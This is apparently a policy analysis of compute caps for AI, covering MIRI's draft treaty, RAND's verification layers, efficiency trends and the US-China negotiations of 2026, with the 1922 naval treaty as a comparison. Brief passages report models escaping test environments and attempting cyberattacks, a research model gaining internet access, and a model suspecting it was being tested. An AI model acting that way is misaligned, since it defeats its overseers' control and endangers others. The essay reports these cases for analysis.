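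Large data centres are also hard to hide because the buildings are big and use a lot of power. Scher and colleagues measure their size in H100-equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip. They think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chips alone for a site of 100,000 would have cost around $3 billion.

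Like a battleship, a large AI project is expensive, depends on scarce industrial skills and occupies a site that outsiders can see. Compute can also be counted, so negotiators can write a numerical limit into a treaty. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they propose limiting the number of computing operations instead.

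### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks would probably cause human extinction. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building it. Their draft sets limits on the number of operations in a training run:

| Training run | Rule |
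|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Report in advance; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing; only listed techniques allowed |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The ban starts below the amount of compute developers were already using. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues cite the Five-Power Treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below the existing level, because it made the powers scrap dozens of capital ships. They add in a footnote that the treaty names the ships to be scrapped. Its replacement timetable does, but its main lists name the ships each power could keep.

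The paper again cites the 1922 treaty as a precedent for governments declaring what they own. Under the draft agreement, any group of connected chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each government would submit a register of these clusters, listing their locations, the type and number of chips, and serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, much as the 1922 treaty defined exactly when a battleship counted as scrapped. Monitors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

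The 1922 treaty had no inspectors, but the draft depends on continuous checks inside data centres, short-notice inspections and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues write that earlier treaties show governments can agree to such measures, but do not guarantee that the measures would work for AI.

### How quickly a government could break the limit

Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip threshold by calculating how long a small cluster would take to perform a given number of operations. On fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. The table extends their calculation to larger clusters by assuming that speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, although real clusters get somewhat less speed from each chip as they grow. The 10²⁶ column corresponds to a threshold that American laws use to identify the most advanced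 models.

| H100-equivalents | Chance of finding a hidden site | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | No declaration required | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | Low | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Uncertain | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Fairly high | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Very high | 3 hours | 12 days |

A rival that noticed a new battleship six months into its construction still had two and a half years to respond, but a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could complete a banned training run in under two weeks. But gathering the chips and preparing a building would take much longer than the run itself, and a rival would have the best chance of noticing during that period. This is why the draft tracks chips as well as training runs.

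Declared chips remain dangerous even when they are tracked. A government with 100,000 of them could expel the inspectors and pass 10²⁴ operations the same afternoon, if its engineers had prepared the run. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem. They write that a government might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure if the coalition destroyed the chips and closed the factories, but they decided against doing so because the chips have valuable uses and they think monitoring can work. Much of the reassurance at Washington came from sinking or scrapping ships, whereas the draft would leave the chips in place under guard.

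### Six layers of verification

A satellite can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much power it uses, but not whether the chips are training a banned model or answering customers' questions. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, try to close this gap. They interviewed 18 specialists and divided the problem into four claims that an inspector would have to confirm:

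- The declared models and their outputs came from the declared training and use.
- The models have the properties the agreement requires, such as acceptable results on safety tests.
- The owners have accounted for all the work done in known data centres.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could be used for violations.

All four claims matter because a cheater would fake whichever was easiest. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent methods, which they call layers. Each could eventually check all four claims, so if one method failed, the others would still provide a check.

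| Layer | What it could reveal | What is missing or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | What code and models a chip ran, from records the chip keeps | Well-tested tamper-proof designs, a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its design, and adoption by chipmakers |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Suitable taps, software to analyse the traffic, and small computing centres that both sides can secure |
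| Sensors, such as power meters | More computing than the owner declared; work that gives different results when inspectors repeat part of it | Suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures, and tests for data designed to fool the check |
| Protected whistleblowers | Hidden sites and false declarations | Available soon, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of what a company is doing | Available soon, but some people lie well |
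| National intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | In use already, but adversarial and hard for third parties to check |

The last layer is essentially the one the naval powers used. They could rely on it because an attaché who saw a battleship's hull knew most of what mattered. An intelligence officer who finds a data centre still has to learn what its chips are doing. The three technical layers are designed to answer that question, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until researchers solve a long list of engineering problems. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that security features able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years to develop.

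A government could also break MIRI's limit with a run too small for RAND's methods to be sure of catching. Baker and colleagues designed those methods for activities that use thousands of chips over several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the level at which MIRI's ban begins.

### What a fixed cap allows after two years

A ton of battleship had roughly the same military value at the end of the naval holiday as at the beginning. Ships improved so slowly that the treaty's negotiators expected each one to serve for twenty years. In AI training, each arithmetic operation becomes more useful every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with fewer operations.

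Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale, then related a model's capability *C* to its training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability a developer gains from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of its methods. Comparisons of different-sized models that Meta had trained in the same way gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same capability a year later with about one-sixth of the compute, since *e* to the power 0.297/0.168 is about six.

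At that rate, if the cap stayed the same for two years, a model trained at the cap would then be as capable as one trained with 36 times as many operations using the methods of two years earlier. To keep capability from rising, governments would have to halve the cap about every 4.6 months.

The estimate is very uncertain. The three Meta families gave different values of *k*, and the plausible range for the yearly gain runs from almost nothing to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues found a yearly gain of about ninefold when they looked at the models with the best methods, whether or not those models were the most capable. MIRI's draft uses a threefold gain, from an earlier study.

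| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute after two years | Cap must halve every | Time until 10²² operations do the work of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times | 7.6 months | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 36 times | 4.6 months | 2.6 years |
| 9 times | 81 times | 3.8 months | 2.1 years |
| 50 times | 2,500 times | 2.1 months | 1.2 years |

The last column shows a problem with the draft agreement. At the central estimate, in about two and a half years, a model that would be illegal to train today would need only 10²² operations to train. A training run of that size requires no report and takes about a week on 16 chips.

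Over ten years, the length of the naval holiday, sixfold yearly gains would multiply to about 60 million. Holding capability constant for that long would mean halving the compute threshold about 26 times. If battleships had improved that quickly per ton, keeping the American fleet at its 1922 strength would have meant cutting its ceiling from 525,000 tons to about nine kilograms. The trend is most unlikely to last a decade, but even a few years of it would force constant renegotiation. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the coalition's technical body could lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China agreed to it. The naval powers needed twelve weeks to settle their battleship ratios, and in 1927 they failed to agree on cruisers.

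### What efficiency does to a ratio

The Five-Power Treaty limited fleets relative to one another. If every country's AI methods improved at the same speed, the ratio between their stocks of chips could still describe their relative strength, even as all the countries grew more capable. That ratio becomes unreliable when one country's methods are better and the others cannot tell by how much.

If two rivals agreed to hold chips in the ratio 5 to 3, and methods improved sixfold a year, the weaker party would draw level if its methods were three and a half months ahead. The difference between the 60 per cent that Japan accepted and the 70 per cent its admirals wanted would equal about one month of progress. Navies had a milder version of this problem because they could not easily judge the quality of each other's ships, but no improvement in gunnery would have made three battleships equal to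 five within a few months.

### Can limits also slow the gains?

MIRI's draft would ban or control research on better training methods, more efficient chips, and ways to train models across scattered sites. Scher and colleagues dislike these restrictions but see no alternative, because capability would otherwise keep rising under any cap. They think the restrictions are feasible partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Checking compliance would still be much harder than counting chips, since a researcher can have a useful idea without any equipment that an inspector could find.

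Limits on chips might slow the research without a ban on ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work. He uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If governments cut research compute to a tenth and labour stayed the same, progress would slow to about 35 per cent of its former speed. The sixfold yearly gain would fall to a little under twofold, so the cap would need to halve only about every thirteen months. But AI systems now supply some of the labour, and a tenfold increase in labour would more than cancel the cut.

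A cap on single training runs would still let a company run thousands of smaller experiments and use the results to make its next permitted run more capable. This is a reason to cap the total number of chips a party holds.

### Leading models below 10²⁶ operations

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that improved methods had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology press report. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one training run.

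California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define frontier models. If leading models fall below that threshold, the laws miss some of the models they are meant to cover. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵. At sixfold yearly gains, that tenfold reduction would offset about fifteen months of progress.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Some plans assume that the coalition can let improved methods spread because it will be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. The less compute a dangerous model needs, the more clusters the coalition has to watch. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its models, so the largest may well have used more than 10²⁶. That is a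 fair caution. Kaplan also still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and later stages of training all use it. His figures therefore weaken the case for a cap on single runs more than the case for a cap on chips.

The pace may have changed as well. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures OpenAI published for its own models, whose pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, and loss measures how badly a model predicts text after it. 机器之心 adds that scores on capability tests have not sped up to the same degree, so nobody yet knows what the faster fall means. Still, the sixfold estimate comes from data up to 2025, so a treaty that lowered its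 cap on a schedule based on that estimate could soon be out of date.

### Capability from longer thinking

A trained model can often solve harder problems if it uses more compute on each answer, for instance by working through many steps before replying. A cap on training compute does not count this extra compute. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that most laws then in preparation assumed that developers would improve models mainly by scaling up pretraining, just as companies were turning to this kind of "reasoning". He was right about that shift, but he also saw growing evidence that pretraining was reaching its limits, and the 2026 figures suggest that it was not.

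Developers teach models to reason through reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining that rewards good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, according to 机器之心, but o1, which reasons at length, scored 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower pretraining loss than o3 but scored only 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit based on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and let the more capable o3 through.

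MIRI's draft avoids part of this problem by counting reinforcement learning as training, but it does much less to limit how long people run finished models. With the methods of 2025, training required much faster connections between chips than running a model did, so inspectors could make training impractical by requiring slow cables. The owner could still use every chip to run permitted models for longer. The naval treaty had a similar gap because it didn't limit speed. Japan rebuilt the *Kongō* and its sister ships to go faster without adding a ship to its total.

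Scher and colleagues thought this gap was tolerable in August 2025, because the models of the time did not seem able to help much in building more dangerous ones. Later evidence has weakened that judgement. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that AI was responsible for 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the share is below half, since the company also increased its research compute. Even on his figures, running models has become a significant part of making better ones, and a treaty that counted only training would leave it out.

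### The same chips for civilian and military work

A battleship had no civilian use, so a government that scrapped one lost only military strength and saved the cost of the crew. The same AI chip can run a chatbot for schools or analyse targets for an air force. Inspectors can recognise an AI chip fairly easily, because it has special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers and far more high-bandwidth memory than a phone chip. But they cannot tell from looking at it who will use it or for what.

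Vaynman and Volpe found that agreements are hardest to reach on technologies that are both widely used and hard to tell from civilian ones. AI compute nearly fits that description. A limit strict enough to reassure a rival's generals would also restrict hospitals, software companies and universities. The governments of 1921 wanted to spend less on their fleets, whereas a compute cap would cost its signatories money. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would hurt industry and financial markets and give up some benefits of AI.

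Exempting civilian work would not solve the problem, because a general-purpose model trained for business can also help with weapons research or cyberattacks. A ban on military models alone could be hard to verify. Baker and colleagues note that a small model is often enough for a specialised military task, and their methods are not designed to find small models.

Armed forces and intelligence agencies also own large computers, including some that have nothing to do with AI. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would get less access to these sensitive sites and rely more on automated checks. This exception is probably necessary to get any military to agree, but it would limit inspection at the sites a rival would worry about most. Scher and colleagues concede that unequal inspection could make the agreement look unfair.

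### Models that can be copied

Once American gunners had sunk the battleship *Washington*, it could never be used in a war. A trained model is a file of weights, and destroying one copy has no effect on the others. A government could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep another copy elsewhere. Deleting a model is therefore not equivalent to scrapping a ship, although governments could scrap the chips that run the models.

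Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had taken more than 10²⁴ operations to train. The developers of many of these models had published the weights, so anyone could download copies, which can no longer be recalled. The draft's separate limit of 10²³ operations on further training is meant only to prevent large improvements to these models, not to stop people from using them. If efficiency gains also apply to further training, that limit will need frequent cuts too.

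Copying also weakens the link between what a country builds and what it has. In 1922 a navy without a shipyard could get a battleship only from someone else, and the treaty banned such transfers. But a government that has never trained a large model could steal one. A cap on chips would still limit how many copies it could run, though small-scale use would be much harder to stop. Baker and colleagues think only two of their layers, the chip features and the cable taps, might detect such use, and engineers have yet to build either.

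### What an inspector might learn

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspectors who can confirm compliance can usually also see a country's weaknesses. This problem is worse for AI. A shipyard inspector might have learned how thick a battleship's armour was, but someone who gets access to a model's weights can take the whole model.

Training methods are almost as valuable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. An inspector who learned of another improvement that large would give their own country the equivalent of seven times as many chips. Yet the draft would have developers show the coalition's staff all their code and data for any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Supervision and a ban on removing storage devices would not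 stop the staff from remembering what they read.

Baker and colleagues hope to reduce the risk by having machines do most of the inspecting. Equipment that both sides had examined would analyse the data from a tap or sensor in a sealed computing centre and report only whether the work matched the declaration, so in principle a rival could check the declaration without learning any secrets. But each side would have to believe that the other had not hidden something in the equipment to steal data or falsify the result. Governments have little experience of trusting each other's computer hardware, and several of the necessary devices do not exist yet.

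An observer outside a site can estimate how many chips it has, but the information that would reassure a rival is inside the computers, along with the most valuable secrets.

### A warning sign with a limited life

Daley, writing on how to check limits on AI, defends training compute as a warning sign that is usable for now but won't last. This seems about right, because a warning sign only tells officials where to look more closely and can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Very large training runs are still expensive and hard to hide, and it makes sense to examine the models they produce. A treaty limit has to do more, because rivals who give up something in return for it need to believe that a party below the limit is less dangerous than one above it, and efficiency gains make that less true every few months.

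Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and pause at each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better methods as well as more compute, so a limit on it would not go out of date as a compute limit would. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argues that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit, including that it leaves out reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心, a developer could also make its loss look worse and give up almost nothing, since customers do not pay for a good loss figure, and a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, as the limit on battleships pushed navies towards cruisers. Anthropic has some early evidence that this shift could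 be less safe. Of four recent Claude models, the larger ones behaved better in its tests, though Kaplan admits that the largest was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested.

Kaplan would combine several measures: loss as an early warning, tests of what finished models can do, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI contributes to AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with about the same access as employees. This would show danger far better than a count of operations, but it would require a level of access that the Admiralty refused to give foreign inspectors in 1932, when the secrets at risk were the size of Britain's stocks of war material.

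## A compute bargain between the United States and China

Even if engineers solved every problem of counting and inspection, the United States and China would still need reasons to sign an agreement limiting compute. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 because it expected to lose an unrestricted naval race, got the freeze on Pacific bases in return and did not think anyone was about to attack it. China has some of the same reasons to accept a limit, but it would have to accept a far wider gap with the United States than Japan did.

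### How large the American lead is

*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) measures a country's compute as its stock of AI chips, weighted by how effective each chip is. It estimates the American lead over China at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. The range is wide because analysts have to guess at the number of chips already installed, the output of Chinese factories, the rate of smuggling and how long chips last. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000.

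New production favours the United States even more than the existing stock does. American and allied export controls keep Chinese factories from buying the best chipmaking equipment. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the plans that Huawei and Nvidia published in 2025. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026, more than most analysts expect, they would supply about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's. He expects the share to fall to 2 per cent in 2027. He wants to keep the controls and so has a reason to show that they work, but his assumptions favour Huawei.

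American chip sales could change the balance faster than Chinese factories can. In December 2025 President Donald Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip that Huawei does not expect to surpass until late 2027. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) reports that the US government would take 25 per cent of the revenue. A January 2026 rule let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as Nvidia sells in the United States, a limit that Phillips-Robins and Tan think could mean 2 million chips.

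McGuire estimates that 3 million H200s would account for about 9 per cent of the computing power Nvidia produces in 2026. The table uses that figure and his high estimate for Huawei to compare the computing power China would gain in a year with what Nvidia would sell elsewhere.

| H200s sold to China in 2026 | China's new compute, as a share of Nvidia's output | Nvidia's other sales against China's new compute |
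|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 25 to 1 |
| 2 million | 10% | 9 to 1 |
| 3 million | 13% | 7 to 1 |

These estimates are rough because they leave out smuggled and rented chips and count everything Nvidia sells outside China as American. They suggest that the American lead will keep growing without H200 sales, but that selling 2 million of the chips would hold it near its present level. Phillips-Robins and Tan consider the January rule too generous and warn that the gap would narrow further if Washington applied the same half share to newer chips.

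So far China has bought few H200s. Phillips-Robins and Tan cited reports in April of orders for more than 2 million, but in November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). McGuire had dismissed China's earlier refusal of a weaker Nvidia chip as a negotiating tactic. *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025), a commentary in The National Interest, argued that China did not want the H200 at all. Almost a year of few orders fits the commentary's view better than McGuire's, and Bessent thinks China is trying to build up its own chip industry.

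On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. This could matter a great deal because most of China's compute comes from American chips it has smuggled in or uses remotely, according to *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026).

### Freezing existing strength at 10 to 1

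Hughes proposed to stop the naval race where it stood, which gave Japan 60 per cent of the American tonnage. France and Italy each got a third. Applying the same principle to compute today would give China between 8 and 11 per cent.

If the United States and China had battleships in a ratio of 10 to 1, China would have 52,500 tons to America's 525,000. Those 52,500 tons equal the difference between the 60 per cent of American tonnage that Japan accepted and the 70 per cent its admirals wanted, a shortfall over which Katō Kanji wept.

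To move from a ratio of 10:1 to the Washington ratio of 5:3, China would need six times as many chips as it has now, or the United States would have to give up five-sixths of its own. American companies own most of those chips and make money from them, so scrapping them would be much harder than scrapping battleships that Congress no longer wanted to pay for.

The negotiators would also have to decide which country a rented chip counts toward. If they counted chips by location, China would get no credit for the chips its companies rent abroad and depend on. If they counted by user, the United States could reduce China's "existing strength" before the talks by cutting off the rentals. The naval powers had a similar argument about how to count unfinished ships, and they adopted the American method.

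Some American politicians already want to fix a ratio of American to Chinese compute, but without a treaty. John Moolenaar, who chairs a House committee on competition with China, would allow chip exports only while American data centres have at least ten times China's compute. Phillips-Robins and Tan would aim for 8 or 9 to 1. Either rule would do little to reassure China, because the United States would estimate the ratio, enforce it and remain free to build as much as it liked. The Washington treaty gave Japan a smaller allowance but also limited the American fleet.

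### China's reasons to accept a smaller share

Katō Tomosaburō thought Japan could not win a shipbuilding race. Chinese leaders have similar grounds for pessimism about chips, but the race in AI models is much closer. Mahmood cites estimates that American laboratories are only six to twelve months ahead. McGuire thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that methods become six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a tenfold advantage in chips equals about fifteen months of progress in methods. At the threefold yearly gain that MIRI's draft assumes, it equals about two years. Either way, Chinese researchers could make up for much of the gap with better methods.

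China may also hope that the Americans will slow down on their own. García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, notes that roughly two-thirds of Americans oppose the construction of data centres. Local opposition blocked or delayed some 75 projects, worth $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. In 1921 Japan could similarly hope that Congress would slow American naval construction, but the naval race was straining Japan's budget too badly for it to wait. Chinese AI shares have fallen 40 per cent since June, according to Mahmood, but investors bear most of those losses, which put less pressure on the government than a naval budget would.

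It is harder to compensate the weaker side than it was in 1922. The ban on new bases made Japan safer because a fleet lost strength as it crossed the Pacific. A cyberattack loses almost nothing over the same distance, so a freeze on islands or data centres near China would not make China safer in the same way. The gap is also wider. By the earlier calculation about fleets, an attacker with a 10 to 1 advantage would have to lose 90 per cent of its strength on the way before the defender was equal, compared with 40 per cent at 5 to 3.

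Washington could offer chips or trade instead, but China is not buying many of the chips it can already get. The tariff cuts under discussion cover about $30 billion of goods on each side, and they would make China richer without protecting it from American AI.

China is in some ways less vulnerable to attack than Japan was, because its nuclear weapons deter an invasion however few chips it has. That protection would weaken if its leaders came to believe American AI could find their missiles or disable the systems that control them. China warned in a 2021 paper that military AI could damage "global strategic balance and stability" (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Mahmood adds that the country's spy chief has called AI a serious threat to Communist Party rule. That fear gives Beijing a reason to want limits even if it trusts the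 United States no more than before.

### The threat of throttling

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, assume that China will not agree to slow AI development if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Under this exchange, which their subtitle calls *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, the United States would refrain from throttling trade with China if both countries paced their AI work. The obvious targets for restrictions are AI chips and rented computing power, for which China depends heavily on American suppliers, though Washington could restrict other trade too.

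Harding also backed his offer with a threat to race Britain and Japan if they refused to limit their fleets, and Katō knew that Japan would lose. American yards could build the ships, so Harding needed nothing from Japan to carry out the threat. Throttling, by contrast, means cutting off a trading partner that can retaliate. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* points to rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need. China controls roughly 70 per cent of the world's supply and restricted exports in 2025.

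Recent American policy makes the threat less convincing. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that the administration avoided new export controls at the end of 2025, even in response to Chinese cyberespionage, because it feared upsetting a trade truce. The administration then loosened the chip rules, and in November 2026 it tightened them. A Chinese official could conclude that Washington will back down if China retaliates, or that it will restrict chips whatever China does. Neither belief would encourage a deal, because a threat works only if the other government expects Washington to carry it out if they refuse and drop it if they agree. The November rules show that the administration will still restrict chips, but it announced them three days before a summit without tying them to any demand for AI limits.

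American hawks want to apply pressure first and negotiate later. Mahmood describes their plan as closing loopholes in export controls and extending the American lead to as much as two years, so that China would prefer a deal soon to a worse one later. China would then be reasoning much as Katō Tomosaburō did, and McGuire's forecasts suggest that the American position in chips will improve with time. But a bigger lead would make any freeze more lopsided, and the Japanese navy's resentment shows how a bad ratio can turn a country's armed forces against a treaty.

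Goldstein and Salib's word "permanently" matters because Japan did not accept a permanent limit either. It could leave after 1936 by giving two years' notice, and it did. China might find a compute deal easier to accept if the deal expired after a few years, or if China's share rose on an agreed schedule. The United States would then gradually give up part of its lead, which it would do only if it valued the slowdown more.

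Mahmood doubts that rivals of unequal strength can agree. He argues that states have jointly regulated a strategically critical technology only when they were already equal or when one had concluded that it could not win, and he cites American treaties with the Soviet Union and Russia on nuclear weapons and missile defence. Japan's acceptance of the Washington treaty supports him, since Katō had concluded that his country could not win. The American decision fits less well, because the United States was the richest power and had the largest building programme, yet gave up the chance of a clear lead over Britain.

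### Why a leader might refuse to stop

A government that expects AI to give it a decisive advantage has little reason to bargain that advantage away. Lonergan quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If he is right, even a good treaty would leave the United States worse off.

A simple calculation, with invented values, shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100, a mutual limit is worth 60, and losing, or losing control of the AI, is worth 0. Let *p* be a country's chance of coming first and *r* the chance that the race ends in a disaster for everyone. Racing is then worth

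100 × *p* × (1 − *r*)

| | Chance of coming first (*p*) | Chance of disaster (*r*) | Value of racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.9 | 0.1 | 81 | Race |
| Follower | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9 | Limit |
| Leader | 0.9 | 0.4 | 54 | Limit |
| Leader | 0.6 | 0.1 | 54 | Limit |

A long lead makes the follower more willing to make a deal but the leader less willing. This is a serious problem for the hawks' plan, because the two-year lead that might persuade China to negotiate could also persuade Washington to withdraw from the talks. The leader has reason to stop racing if it thinks the race is dangerous in itself or doubts that its lead is secure.

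The American government of 1921 did not face this temptation in the same form. A larger fleet would have strengthened its position in the Pacific, but nobody expected fifteen more battleships to settle the contest between the great powers for good, since rivals would have had years to respond.

No one knows whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage. A lead of six to twelve months might be enough if AI soon speeds up its own development, or it might disappear as others copy the methods. The chance of disaster is just as uncertain. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development, after unreleased models had escaped from their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. A president who shared their concern could favour a limit even if the country had a long lead.

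Trump had not taken that view by November. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed regulation that would suppress AI and said, "Frankly, I won't allow that" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)).

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met three times between May and November. Around the first summit, in Beijing, they mostly eased trade restrictions. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that the United States relaxed some controls on AI chips and China suspended its export controls on rare earths until November.

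AI was a bigger topic at the second summit, in Washington in September. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and to set up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents. China added in its statement that "AI must be kept under human control". Bessent later said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

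In Shenzhen on 19 November he was a little warmer, telling NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and AI should not launch major military operations by itself. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

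The pledge extends a 2024 statement in which the two countries agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It could help prevent an accident, and both governments have selfish reasons to keep it, since neither wants software to start a war on its behalf. But it removes no weapons or chips. A government planning an attack could sign it and have an officer approve the order. An outsider would find it very hard to tell whether that officer had made a real decision or just accepted the software's recommendation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

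Lonergan does not count the September measures as arms control, because they restrain neither country and have no enforcement or verification. She compares them to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that made rivals less secretive and helped them talk in a crisis. The September measures also resemble the Four-Power Treaty's promise to consult. But that treaty also removed a threat by ending the Anglo-Japanese alliance, and the 2026 agreements remove no comparable threat.

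The presidents set no limits on chips, training runs or model capabilities, and arranged no inspections. They also left their disputes over chip exports and rare earths unresolved, though these are the areas where each country has the most to offer the other. They are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they are expected to discuss tariffs. Before the September summit, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judged in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country was ready to slow down, and the autumn's diplomacy has so far supported their judgment.

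### Companies that slow down alone

Some American companies have delayed or paused training without a treaty. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He wanted the time to improve security and alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). OpenAI had earlier paused training and testing of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

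Hughes thought that no power should make such sacrifices alone, and the fact that the United States did not follow Britain's halt in 1919 supports him. Anthropic's delay is also small. The company is continuing smaller-scale research, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

A Chinese planner would find little reassurance in the delay. The chips are still there, other American companies can carry on, and the American government has promised nothing. The delay may be good evidence of Amodei's motives, but he does not decide how the United States will use AI against China.

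The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, does not commit the United States to such restraint either. Mahmood writes that it provides for internal safety controls and outside audits but does not legally compel the signatories to act. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued before the September summit that key groups might not take up the idea of pacing until at least one of the two governments treated it as at least a possibility. It thought a deal would require mutual self-interest rather than trust.

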